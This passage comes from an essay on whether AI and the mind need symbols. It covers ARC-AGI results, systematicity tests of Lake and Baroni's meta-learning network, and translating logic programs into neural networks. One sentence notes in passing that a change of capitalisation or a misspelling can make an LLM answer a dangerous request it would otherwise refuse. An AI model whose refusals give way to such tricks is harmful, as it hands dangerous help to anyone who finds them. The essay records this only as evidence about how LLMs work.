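LLMs made this second way of specifying a task far more general. In 2009, getting a machine to do something new usually meant encoding the task by hand as facts, rules and goals, or collecting examples and training a network for that task alone. The user of an LLM can describe a task in ordinary words or include a few examples in the request, and the model adapts without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Griffiths and colleagues mention a request for a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many prime numbers, a task for which no programmer had written a formal model.

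A defender of premise 2 could answer that the request consists of words, and words are symbols. That is true, but the original claim was about formal modelling, and an ordinary English request is not a logic program or a grammar. The premise was fair in 2009, but it no longer describes how people set tasks for machines.

The rule of subject-verb agreement still explains why an LLM writes "dogs chase" and not "dogs chases". Griffiths and colleagues keep this explanatory role for symbolic systems.

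### Where the training data come from

Griffiths and colleagues add that networks have shown human-like symbolic abilities only after training on data from symbolic systems, such as language, computer code and mathematics. This helps the case for symbols. Developers also use symbolic checkers to grade an LLM's reasoning during training. Networks that learned from first-person video, or from as much text as a child hears, do not yet have strong symbolic abilities. The claim about data fits a model that writes programs but not a network that tells cats from dogs, since no symbolic system produced the animals, although people usually supply the labels.

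The claim is strongest for code, because a compiler rejects a program that breaks the rules of the programming language. For ordinary language, the claim assumes part of what is in dispute. If human brains only approximate a grammar, then the people who wrote the training text were not strictly symbolic systems, and LLMs learned from the output of other networks. In that case, the evidence supports only the conclusion that the data must largely fit a symbolic description.

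LLMs train on trillions of words, while estimates for a child range from 10 million to 100 million, at least 10,000 times fewer. Networks trained on the smaller amount have weaker linguistic abilities. Children must therefore get more out of each example or favour the right generalisations from the start, a preference that learning theorists call an inductive bias. Suppose a learner hears that "1, 2 → 3" is valid and has to guess another valid string. A learner who thinks in terms of the number line may guess "3, 4 → 5", while one who matches characters may guess "3, 4 → 3", and the example is consistent with both.

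Until recently, only models with built-in symbols reproduced the biases that let people learn from a few examples. With meta-learning, a neural network can acquire such biases without having them built in. The network practises on many small learning problems, each with a few examples and a test, and gets better at learning from examples of that kind. If shape always decides which objects belong together in the practice problems, the network will use shape to sort objects it has never seen. But in some of this research, formal languages supply the practice problems, so the training data still relies on symbols.

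### The format inside the system

Multiplying two 50-digit numbers is one of the strongest cases for having symbols inside the system. One wrong digit makes the answer wrong, and a calculator gets every digit right because it applies the rules of arithmetic to digits. Translation between languages does not support the case for symbols, because learned networks have replaced the programs that engineers once built from hand-written grammars.

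Griffiths and colleagues conclude that combining ideas, producing new sentences and learning quickly are no longer evidence that the mind uses symbols, because neural networks now do all three. They do not claim that LLMs think as people do. A change of capitalisation or a misspelling can make an LLM answer a dangerous request that it would otherwise refuse, and such changes should not affect a system of general rules in this way. Griffiths and colleagues also allow that networks may succeed by implementing symbols internally, which researchers can investigate only by examining the networks' internal workings.

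Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, gives a reason why machines might need symbols less and less. Sun's "Compression Principle" is that every model simplifies reality, and that explicit symbolic reasoning makes up for what the simplification left out. A traffic light reduces the positions and speeds of the vehicles at a crossing to red, yellow or green, and a driver reasons from the colour. Self-driving cars that track one another and predict one another's paths could judge directly whether it is safe to cross. Sun infers that the richer a system's model of the world, the less explicit reasoning it needs. Early computers had little memory and data, so they had to simplify drastically and reason a great deal.

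The essay contains no experiments, and its principle has two problems. First, as Sun writes, reasoning cannot restore information that the simplified model never represented. If another car runs a red light, no inference from "my light is green" will reveal it. Second, some tasks require reasoning even when the model omits nothing. In chess, the rules and the current position contain everything that matters, yet finding a good move still takes search.

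Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a similar lesson from the history of AI in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helps for a while, until general methods that exploit ever cheaper computing overtake them. In speech recognition, for example, statistical methods beat programs that contained expert knowledge about words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the same month, in *A Better Lesson*, that successful systems still relied on human knowledge. People designed the networks that succeeded at recognising images, and built in the assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture.

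Sutton's lesson is also weaker evidence against symbols than it may seem, because Sutton was criticizing hand-coded knowledge. The two general methods he recommended were learning and search, and Newell and Simon had proposed that symbol systems solve problems by search. A symbolic program that searched for its own rules would be compatible with both positions.

### AlexNot and the ARC puzzles

Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built such a program and named it AlexNot, after AlexNet, the network whose success at recognising images in 2012 set off the current AI boom. They tested it on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet devised to measure how well a system handles problems it has never seen. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and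 the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles have the same rule, so programmers cannot write the rules in advance, and the examples are far too few to train an ordinary network from scratch. Puzzles in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, usually combine two or more rules. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public without training solved each of its tasks.

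AlexNot contains no neural network. It uses an evolutionary search, in which better candidates give rise to new ones, to find a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. Hand-written pattern-matchers for basic ideas such as movement and counting guide the search. The preference for short programs makes the result likely to generalise. Listing three grids of 10 by 10 cells, with ten possible colours, takes about 300 × log₂ 10 ≈ 1,000 bits, and a program that memorised them would need about as many. A program that mirrors the grid from left to right might take a few dozen bits and reproduce all three.

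AlexNot solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per task at a cost of $0.000035. Case and Danger compare this with the top three scores on the private tasks in the 2025 contest, which ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, lists as 24.0, 16.5 and 12.6 per cent. Those systems cost about $0.20 per task, over 5,000 times as much. The scores are only loosely comparable, because developers can study the public tasks but not the private ones. Combined with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, AlexNot reached 31.53 per cent on the leaderboard of Kaggle, which hosts the contest. Case and Danger take this as a sign that neural and symbolic methods together beat either alone. The size of the gain is uncertain, since NVARC's 24.0 per cent comes from the previous year's final ranking.

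Neural systems have since scored much higher. ARC Prize's *Results* gives November 2026 scores on ARC-AGI-2 of 95.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 94.2 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 93.8 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Contest entries, which must run offline on limited hardware, improved almost as much. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning private score of 91.25 per cent, up from 24.03 a year earlier.

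AlexNot therefore shows that a purely symbolic program can solve some unfamiliar problems, and at a tiny fraction of the price. But it is weak evidence that a capable system must be symbolic inside, because the most successful systems on the same kind of puzzle are LLMs, and no programmer gave them a symbolic format for the puzzles. Case and Danger themselves do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

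### Symbols as an outside aid

The strongest contest entries do use symbols, though. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Several copies of an LLM independently write programs to transform the grids and test them on the examples, and a further step inspects the solutions and revises the answers. AlexNot also searches for programs, but a network proposes them, and the LLM uses the program as a tool.

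ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, lets researchers measure how much such aids matter. It consists of small games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has to discover both the rules and the goal by trying actions. Players score higher the fewer actions they need compared with people. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what had happened so far, and use the program to plan its moves. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.33 to 95.35 per cent with the same weights. Rerunning the games that had gone badly and keeping the better result helped, but can hardly account for a gain of 82 points.

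Part of that gain is possible without any program. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the same model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when it kept its earlier reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, so the low starting score was partly due to forgetting.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's tests of the model in two setups, neither of which let it run code. When the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, it scored at most 62.7 per cent. When the software also preserved its hidden reasoning, it scored up to 99.9 per cent. Being able to run a program therefore greatly helps GPT-5.6 Sol on these games, but the stronger GPT-6 Astra does not need it. The people who set the human baseline also had no code, and no scratch pad.

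GPT-6 Astra's notes are highly symbolic. In one game the model wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to record an ordered series of changes to two coloured mechanisms, using a shorthand nobody had designed. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, then added programs for combat and for the guards' patrols. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, found this "extraordinarily vindicating". In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he adds that the key question is how robust the ability is, and that outsiders know little about how the system works.

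The notes fit Newell and Simon's hypothesis better than Hitzler and Kühnberger's premise. They consist of reusable tokens, they last until the model replaces them, and the model acts on them, so an LLM together with its notes comes close to a physical symbol system. Yet Astra invented the notation itself, without any person encoding the game, after training on text and code rather than on a theory that unifies networks and logic. The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent means that the notes left out something useful. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these tests whether the hidden reasoning that filled the gap was also symbolic.

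The results also go against the simple form of Sun's trade-off, under which a model with a richer grasp of the game should use less explicit symbolism. ARC Prize found similar notes in weaker models, but Astra's were more precise and held more information. The results fit Sun's other prediction better, that symbols will survive mainly because people need them to understand and supervise machines, much as pedestrians would still want a traffic light at a crossing full of self-driving cars. ARC Prize's researchers could follow Astra's plans by reading its notes, but they could not see its hidden reasoning.

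## Systematicity as evidence for symbols in the mind

LLMs do many complex tasks without a built-in symbolic format, but human minds might still use one. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn gave the best-known argument that they do. It starts from systematicity, the fact that a mind able to think one thought can also think structurally related ones. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John".

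The opposite would be learning a language from a phrase book. A tourist can memorise the phrase for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and still have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because learning one entry teaches nothing about the others. People do learn vocabulary in this way, and someone can know the word "cat" but not "deciduous conifer". No native speaker knows the sentences of a language like this, however. Fodor and Pylyshyn call an imaginary mind with such gaps "punctate", and they want a theory that explains why punctate minds do not exist. Their argument has four steps:

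1. Human thought is systematic.
2. A symbolic system is systematic because of the way it builds its expressions.
3. Nothing in the design of a neural network makes it systematic.
4. So the mind is a symbolic system at the level that psychology studies, and a network can explain only how the brain implements that system.

If understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses, then the systematicity of thought follows from the systematicity of language. Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the claim about thought to animals. If an animal can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, they expect it can also learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They accept that this is an empirical question, but say they are prepared to bet on the answer.

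A simple grammar rule shows why symbols produce the pattern. Suppose a sentence can consist of a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase. If "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases and "loves" is a verb, then "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl" are all sentences. Anyone who has learned the rule and these words can form all four. The words must also contribute roughly the same meaning to each sentence, a property linguists call compositionality. Idioms lack this property, so knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is little help in understanding "the man kicked the bucket".

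A network can encode the thought that John loves the girl without any such rule. In a scheme that Fodor and Pylyshyn take from Hinton, one unit might stand for John as the lover and another for the girl as the beloved. The thought that the girl loves John would need two other units, for the girl as the lover and John as the beloved. These are as unrelated to the original pair as a unit for "has a handle", so the network could have one pair without the other.

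Fodor and Pylyshyn infer that thoughts are made of reusable parts because nothing else seems to explain systematicity. Like Newell and Simon's case that intelligence requires symbols, their argument weakens once a rival explanation appears. But it assumes less than older arguments. The argument from an unlimited number of possible sentences, for example, has to explain away the fact that people get lost in long ones. Systematicity concerns short, ordinary sentences, so there is much less to dispute.

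### Why a complete list explains nothing

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) uses a tiny language to show why a network would not answer the argument by storing all the related sentences, even though its behaviour would have no gaps. The language has four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, where a and b might be Ann and Bill and R might mean "sees". The simplest way to store it is a lookup table with four entries. A speaker with this table never makes a mistake, and behaves just as systematically as a speaker who has two names, a relation and a rule for combining them.

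If every speaker has all four sentences, the rule explains why and the table does not. A table can include or omit each sentence, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible tables, and all of them work equally well. The rule allows only the complete set, because anyone who can build aRb from its parts can also build bRa. With ten names there are 100 sentences and 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible tables, so without the rule it would be an enormous coincidence for every speaker to have the complete one.

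Goodale and Mascarenhas add that the brain may well store such a small language as a list, which is probably the most efficient way. They argue that scientists need a description in terms of names and relations to see and explain the pattern. So a network that behaved perfectly would still leave the original question open, and Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could behave systematically.

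Unlike a lookup table, a network that learns uses the same weights to process aRb and bRa, so training on one sentence can change how it processes the other. If some form of learning reliably enabled a network to process all such related sentences after training on only some of them, it would explain systematicity. A supporter of networks would have to show that such learning exists and that people learn in a similar way.

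### Objections to the premises

Critics such as Johnson (2004), in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, doubt that people are as systematic as the argument requires. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves discuss idioms as one exception and concede that nobody knows exactly how systematic natural languages are. People also fail at particular sentences for reasons unrelated to grammar. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine someone who stumbles over "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" after a bad experience with a man named Bill. The usual defence separates competence, what a person's knowledge makes possible, from performance, what the person does on a given occasion. That defence is reasonable for memory lapses and bad experiences, but a theorist who attributes every failure to performance can no longer learn from evidence whether people are systematic.

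The premise about symbolic systems also has exceptions. A programmer can write a grammar in which only Ann may introduce people, and only Bill and Claire may be introduced or receive an introduction. The system can then represent "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Bill introduced Ann to Claire", although it is as symbolic as any other. Goodale and Mascarenhas, who give this example in logical notation, reply that the extra restriction makes this grammar more complex than the unrestricted one, so symbolic systems are systematic "by default". But then symbols explain systematicity only when combined with the simplest rules, and an advocate of networks can ask for a similar allowance, such as ordinary training on varied data.

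Smolensky designed networks that bind items to their roles in a structure, which gives the networks parts to recombine. Chater and Oaksford concluded from such work that structured representation cannot be the main point of disagreement. Critics usually respond to these designs with a dilemma, which *Connectionism and the language of thought* sets out and rejects. They argue that a network without structured representations merely associates things and can explain little of thought, while a network with them merely implements a symbolic system and tells psychologists nothing new. The second half of the dilemma works only if structured representations in a network behave exactly like symbols. Smolensky denied that they do, because he thought symbolic rules describe a network only approximately.

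### Systematic behaviour and systematic representation

The 1988 argument is about representations, but most experiments on networks measure behaviour. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) argue in their survey, *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, that researchers have often confused the two. They compare the problem with one in animal psychology. An experimenter shows an animal two identical shapes, then lets it choose between another identical pair and a mixed pair. An animal that chooses the identical pair seems to grasp the relation "same", but later experiments found that some animals solved the task by responding to how much variety a set of items contained, without considering relations.

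Tests for networks can go wrong in the same way. In 1994, the computer scientist Robert Hadley distinguished three levels of systematicity, which Vegner and colleagues use to determine what a test demands. Suppose a learner has seen "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim".

- **Weak:** the learner can handle "Mary loves John", in which each word stands where it has stood before.
- **Quasi:** the learner can also handle new sentences with embedded clauses, such as "Jim knows that Mary loves John", if it has seen sentences of that shape and each word in its position.
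- **Strong:** the learner can handle a word in a position that it never occupied in training, such as a name as subject after meeting it only as object.

Hadley considered the strong level closest to what people do, but many well-known tests require much less. In SCAN, a test from 2018, a network must translate commands such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice" into sequences of actions. In its simplest version, the experimenters withhold a random portion of the 20,910 commands for testing. Vegner and colleagues point out that even when 98 per cent are withheld, every test command without "and" appears in the training data, eight times on average. A network can therefore do well on this version with only weak systematicity.

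A test can also make a network look worse than it is. In COGS, networks translate English sentences into logical formulas. The same kinds of network did much better on new sentence structures when other researchers removed irrelevant symbols from the formulas and changed the variable numbering, without changing what the formulas meant.

Examining a network's internal activity gives better evidence, but systematic representations do not produce systematic behaviour unless the rest of the network uses them. Vegner and colleagues describe an experiment in which a network learned a task that required recombining several hidden variables. The experimenters could decode these variables from the network's activity, yet the network did not use them on unfamiliar combinations, and failed. It succeeded only after they added a second network that received the variables explicitly.

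### A network trained to be systematic

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, made the best-known claim to have answered the 1988 argument. They began by measuring how systematic people are. They taught 25 people a small artificial language whose words stand for coloured circles or for operations on them. The exact pairing of words and meanings varied between people, but one version went like this:

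- "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one.
- "fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" gives red, red, red.
- "blicket" puts the colour on its left on both sides of the colour on its right, so "wif blicket dax" gives green, red, green.
- "kiki" swaps what stands on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" gives blue, red.

The participants did not see these rules. They studied 14 strings with their answers and then worked out the answers to 10 new strings. One of the studied strings was "wif blicket dax kiki lug". The first three words give green, red, green, the last gives blue, and "kiki" puts the blue in front, so the answer is blue, green, red, green. A fourth colour word, "zup", appeared in the studied strings only on its own. One of the new strings was "zup fep", so participants had to apply "fep" to a word they had never seen it with.

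Lake and Baroni used a transformer, the design that LLMs also use, with about 1.4 million adjustable weights and no symbolic components. They trained it by meta-learning on 100,000 practice problems, each with its own randomly generated language of four colour words and three operations. The network received the studied strings, their answers and a new string as a single input, and had to produce the circles for the new string. Memorising any one language did not help, because the words changed meaning from problem to problem. After training, Lake and Baroni froze the weights, so the network had to work out each new language from the examples in its input.

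They also wanted the network to make human mistakes. People often translated word by word, as if "fep" were the name of a colour. In a fifth of the practice cases the target was therefore a typical error of this sort instead of the correct answer. The most systematic of ten training runs compared with people as follows, when the network sampled from its range of possible answers:

| | People | Network |
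|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to new strings | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any studied | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that were word-by-word translations | 24.4% | 56.3% |

The similar totals are partly by design, since Lake and Baroni chose the share of errors in training to match human accuracy. Other results are better evidence that the training worked. When the same network gave only its most likely answer, it got every string right. An average run got 92.9 per cent right, according to their supplement. The same type of network without meta-learning, trained only on the 14 studied strings, got none of the 10 new ones right in any of ten runs.

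Lake and Baroni concluded that they had successfully addressed the challenge, but they also reported where their method fails. On SCAN, meta-learning cut the error rate to 0.22 per cent or less on new combinations of words. The error rate was 100 per cent on SCAN commands that needed longer outputs than any in training, and on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS. They expect the method to succeed only when a new problem resembles the practice problems. They suggest that children might sharpen their systematicity through incentive and practice, but say that their own training procedure is not a plausible account of childhood.

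### New strings and new rules

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version of the network that had generalised best, which had learned from correct answers only. They kept the studied strings and the three operations of the original experiment, and generated 100 random new strings to interpret. For each one they tried every way of assigning words to colours, which should make no difference to a system that follows rules. The network got 51 of the strings right under every assignment and 25 wrong under every assignment. On the other 24, its success depended on which word meant which colour.

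One failure was on a string that differs by only one word from one that Lake and Baroni had tested successfully. In the words used above, the original was "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", and the new string was "wif blicket zup kiki zup fep". If "zup" means yellow, the right answer to the new string is yellow, yellow, yellow, green, yellow, green. The network gave this answer under 1,993 of 4,320 assignments, or 46 per cent. The original is the easier test because its answer is six yellow circles, and a network that confused their order would still have been right.

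Accuracy also depended on colour. The network got 16 per cent right when yellow was the colour of the word that appeared only on its own, compared with 62 per cent for green. In response, Lake privately suggested shuffling the order of the studied strings, in case the original order had caused the errors. Shuffling raised overall accuracy from 46 to 64 per cent and accuracy for yellow to 41 per cent. Goodale and Mascarenhas take this as a further sign of fragility, because the order of the examples should not matter either. Some wrong answers are defensible if the words are grouped differently. Counting all of those as correct raises accuracy to at most 70 per cent with the fixed order and 86 per cent with shuffling.

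They then changed the meaning of "fep" from "repeat three times" to "repeat n times". All operations in the practice problems had produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn to repeat a colour any number of times in that range, though less reliably as n grew, but it could not learn to repeat it nine times. It also failed at one, where the answer is the colour itself, so limited memory cannot explain the failures. Outside the range, it failed even when the string it was asked about was one of the study examples and it only had to copy the answer. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any rules of length four, it could not reliably learn those rules, even though it had practised shorter and longer ones.

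The result seems to conflict with a finding in the supplement, where Lake and Baroni report over 99 per cent accuracy on 26 operations that appeared in no practice problem. But each of those operations produced exactly eight circles, which is inside the range, and the test strings only applied them to pairs of colour words. Together, the experiments suggest that the network learned to recombine and extend familiar kinds of rule, and did not learn what a rule is in general. This agrees with the limits that Lake and Baroni described, but not with their claim to have met the challenge.

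The comparison with people is less complete. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would have no trouble with the missing length, but they ran no human participants. The original 25 participants saw only ten test strings and got nearly a fifth of the answers wrong, so nobody knows how they would have done on the other random strings. But people did manage the task without 100,000 practice problems in it, and anyone who attributes human systematicity to training has to explain how.

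Neither Lake nor Baroni seems to have published a reply to the 2026 tests. A year earlier, Griffiths and colleagues, including Lake, wrote that a gap between networks and people remains but is "smaller than ever before".

### Two verdicts from 2025

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, tested the same model and found further errors. In one of their test languages, one word meant "twice" and another meant "thrice". The only example of the word for "twice" was a colour word followed by the words for "thrice" and then "twice", with six circles as the answer. The word must mean "twice" because three times two is six, whereas reading both words as "thrice" would give nine. The network still tended to treat "twice" as "thrice", and it got 41 per cent of answers right on this language, its worst result.

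They also found that 179 of the 200 languages Lake and Baroni had set aside for validation had the same combination of operations as some training language, ignoring which words named the operations. The network could therefore have memorised the combinations and needed only to work out which word named which operation. This makes its high scores on the validation languages weaker evidence of systematicity. It does not affect the comparison with people, because Lake and Baroni had kept the language used in that experiment, and every relabelling of its words and colours, out of training.

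Woydt and colleagues conclude that neural networks have not yet learned systematic composition and that symbolic representations inside a network are essential for it. They recommend hybrid designs, and training that lets a model check and correct its guesses about the rules. The model they tested could not do this because it had to produce its answer directly.

Vegner and colleagues consider the evidence mixed and leave open whether a network needs systematic representations at all. They think a network that passed a well-designed test of systematic behaviour without such representations would overcome the 1988 challenge and be a theoretical breakthrough. The papers also disagree about what counts as proof. Woydt and colleagues would accept either an inspection of a network's representations or a broad range of behavioural tests on unfamiliar problems. Vegner and colleagues think that behaviour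 alone cannot establish how a network represents anything, so researchers must also look inside it.

Vegner and colleagues make the stronger argument about representations. Woydt and colleagues found errors in one network trained with one method, which does not show that every successful network must contain symbols. The recommendation of a hybrid design would need support from tests in which such a design succeeds where a purely neural one fails.

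### Current large models

A network with 1.4 million parameters is a poor guide to what LLMs can do. In 2023 Lake and Baroni also gave their task to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. It got 58 per cent right in the most favourable setup and 14 per cent when the examples came in random order. Goodale and Mascarenhas cite the 58 per cent in 2026 as a reason to doubt that broad training produces systematic behaviour, but GPT-4 is now several generations old.

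The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles pose a similar challenge to newer models, and the leading models now score above 90 per cent. These scores are strong evidence that networks can work out and combine unfamiliar rules, at least in behaviour. But the puzzles are not a controlled test of Hadley's strong level. Vegner and colleagues think the ARC puzzles may require that level, but see no objective way to judge because the designers did not systematically describe how the puzzles are constructed.

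Strong systematicity is also hard to test in LLMs. It means using an item in a position that it never occupied in training, and outsiders cannot check this without knowing the training data. Vegner and colleagues therefore suggest limiting claims of strong systematicity to networks that researchers train themselves, on data they control. Such networks are usually small, so the claim is hardest to test on the models that behave most systematically.

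## How far apart the two traditions are

Premise 3 of the 2009 argument is that the neural and symbolic approaches are orthogonal, so progress in one brings little or no progress in the other. For example, a faster version of back-propagation doesn't help a logician prove that forward chaining is sound, and such a proof doesn't help anyone train a network.

If two traditions contradict each other, evidence for one counts against the other, so they are not orthogonal. Smolensky claimed such a conflict when he called his hypotheses about the mind "incompatible" with those behind traditional models. Rival traditions compete for the same work, as hand-written grammars and learned networks once did in machine translation. Traditions are complementary if each does well what the other does badly. Complementary traditions can also be orthogonal, and Hitzler and Kühnberger thought the neural and symbolic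 traditions were both. If so, their complementary strengths would make them worth joining, but because they are orthogonal, nobody could join them by adding up existing results.

Hitzler and Kühnberger tied the claim to "the state of the art in the corresponding disciplines", so it could be true of researchers in 2009 without being true of neural networks and logic themselves.

In a talk that January, Hitzler (2009), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration*, listed the strengths and weaknesses of each side. The table builds on those lists and adds what each side counts as success:

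| | Symbolic tradition | Neural tradition |
|---|---|---|
| What the system represents | Statements that are true or false, built from parts | Lists of numbers |
| How knowledge enters | People write down facts and rules | Training on examples adjusts the weights |
| What counts as success | Every conclusion follows from the facts and rules | Few errors on new examples |
| How the system fails | One wrong fact can produce absurd conclusions, and long deductions can take too much time | Nobody can trace a wrong answer to its cause, and deeply nested structures cause trouble |

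The two traditions have very different standards of success. A network that classifies 99 per cent of new photographs correctly may be excellent, while a logic program that draws one false conclusion in a hundred from true facts has a bug. Mistakes in the data also affect them very differently. If someone adds Parent(Bob, Alice) to the family facts by mistake, the grandparent rule implies that Alice is her own grandmother, whereas one wrong example among thousands usually changes a trained network very little.

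One way to measure the distance between the traditions is to translate between them. If logic programs have equivalent neural networks and vice versa, results about one can be useful for the other. The two kinds of system can compute the same things, and Besold and colleagues add that each can simulate the other with at most polynomial overhead, so the extra computation doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. But researchers also need a method of translation that preserves what makes each kind of system useful.

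### A logic program as a network

The neural-symbolic learning cycle requires translating rules into a network before training and translating the trained network back into rules afterwards. The initial rules may be incomplete, and people can inspect the extracted rules or put them into a new network. Bader and Hitzler noted in 2005 that studies often covered only part of the cycle.

Steffen Hölldobler and Yvonne Kalinke published a method for the first translation in 1994. Bader and Hitzler illustrate it with a program of five rules, in which each letter stands for a whole statement, such as "it is raining":

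- a
- b ← a
- c ← a, b
- d ← e
- e ← d

The first line is a fact, meaning a rule without conditions. Hölldobler and Kalinke translated a function that captures the program's meaning, rather than translating its text directly. Logicians call this function the immediate consequence operator and write it as T. Given a set of statements assumed to be true, T returns the conclusion of every rule whose conditions are all in the set. For example, T({a}) = {a, b}, because a is a fact and b follows from a. The statement c is missing because b was not in the input set.

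The network has one input unit and one output unit for each statement, and one hidden unit for each rule. A hidden unit receives a connection of weight 1 from each condition of its rule. Its threshold is the number of conditions minus 0.5, so the unit for c ← a, b has a threshold of 1.5 and fires only if both a and b are active. The unit for the fact a has no conditions and a threshold of −0.5, so it always fires. Each hidden unit sends a connection of weight 1 to the output unit for its conclusion, which has a threshold of 0.5, so one active rule switches it on. If a condition contains "not", its connection has weight −1 and it does not count toward the threshold.

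One pass through this network computes T once. Connecting each output unit back to the input unit for the same statement makes the network apply T again and again:

| Pass | Starting with nothing true | Starting with only d true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | {} | {d} |
| 1 | {a} | {a, e} |
| 2 | {a, b} | {a, b, d} |
| 3 | {a, b, c} | {a, b, c, e} |
| 4 | {a, b, c} | {a, b, c, d} |
| 5 | {a, b, c} | {a, b, c, e} |

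Starting from the empty set, the network settles on {a, b, c}, exactly the statements that follow from the program. Starting from {d}, it never settles, because d makes e true on the next pass and e makes d true on the pass after that. If d and e both start true, they keep each other true, and the network settles on all five statements although no fact supports d or e.

The program must be restricted to guarantee that the network settles on the same answer from every starting state. It is enough for the program to be acyclic, meaning that every statement can be given a number, called its level, so that the conclusion of each rule has a higher level than any of its conditions. The first three rules allow this, with a at level 1, b at level 2 and c at level 3. The last two don't, since d would have to be above e and e above d. Statements at the lowest level depend on no others, so they have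 their final values after one pass. Those at the next level depend only on these and are final after two passes, and so on.

Programs with "not" can lack a stable state, as the single rule p ← not p does. *Logic Programs and Connectionist Networks*, by Hitzler, Hölldobler and Seda, gives a more general condition for settling. The network settles on one answer from any start if and only if there is a suitable measure of distance between sets of statements under which T always brings two sets closer together by some fixed factor.

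The translation is exact for propositional programs. A program with m statements and n rules becomes a network of 2m + n units. One pass takes two steps regardless of the number of rules, because all the hidden units compute at the same time.

The network cannot shorten a long chain of reasoning, however. If each of 1,000 statements follows from the one before, the network needs 1,000 passes and has no advantage over an ordinary computer. If half of the statements are facts and each of the others follows from one of them, two passes are enough at any size. The limit probably applies beyond neural networks. Hitzler and colleagues point out that computer scientists expect no parallel machine to speed up such problems dramatically.

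### Why the network needs a hidden layer

A network whose inputs fed the outputs directly would be simpler, but it can't compute T for every program. Take the two rules p ← r, s and p ← q, t, which together make p true when (r and s) or (q and t) holds. Suppose a single threshold unit could compute p from the four inputs, with weights w_r, w_s, w_q and w_t and threshold θ. It would have to fire when only r and s are true, and also when only q and t are true:

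w_r + w_s > θ and w_q + w_t > θ

Adding these gives w_r + w_s + w_q + w_t > 2θ. But the unit must stay silent when only r and q are true, and also when only s and t are true:

w_r + w_q ≤ θ and w_s + w_t ≤ θ

Adding these gives w_r + w_s + w_q + w_t ≤ 2θ, which contradicts the first sum, so no such unit exists.

Textbooks usually show the need for a middle layer with "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A program for "exclusive or" needs "not", but the proof above, like a similar one by Hitzler and colleagues with three rules, applies to programs without "not", so even very simple logic needs the middle layer. That layer is also easy to understand in Hölldobler and Kalinke's network, because each rule has its own identifiable unit, unlike in Hinton's family-tree network.

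### Training the network

The 1994 network cannot learn by back-propagation, because a small change in a threshold unit's weights almost always leaves its output unchanged.

Garcez and Zaverucha (1999) solved this problem in *The connectionist inductive learning and logic programming system*. Their system, usually called CILP, gave the hidden units a smooth S-shaped response instead of a sudden jump. The network could still compute T, and back-propagation could now train it.

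Such networks are harder to train when they start out as faithful copies of logical rules, as the response function from Hinton's network can illustrate. With weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, a smooth unit for the rule c ← a, b outputs 0.62 when both conditions are true and 0.38 when only one is, which separates true from false poorly. With weights of 10 and a threshold of 15, the outputs are 0.993 and 0.007, so the unit behaves almost like a logical "and". But the response curve is about 35 times flatter at those points, so the same error changes the weights far less.

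Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik developed KBANN at about the same time as Hölldobler and Kalinke's method, and it also turned rules into a trainable network. KBANN limited how many conditions a rule could have and how many rules could share a conclusion, and CILP removed those limits. There was some evidence that starting from rules helps. Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler report in *Connectionist Model Generation* (2007) that Towell and Shavlik's networks outperformed both hand-built classifiers and systems that learned from data alone.

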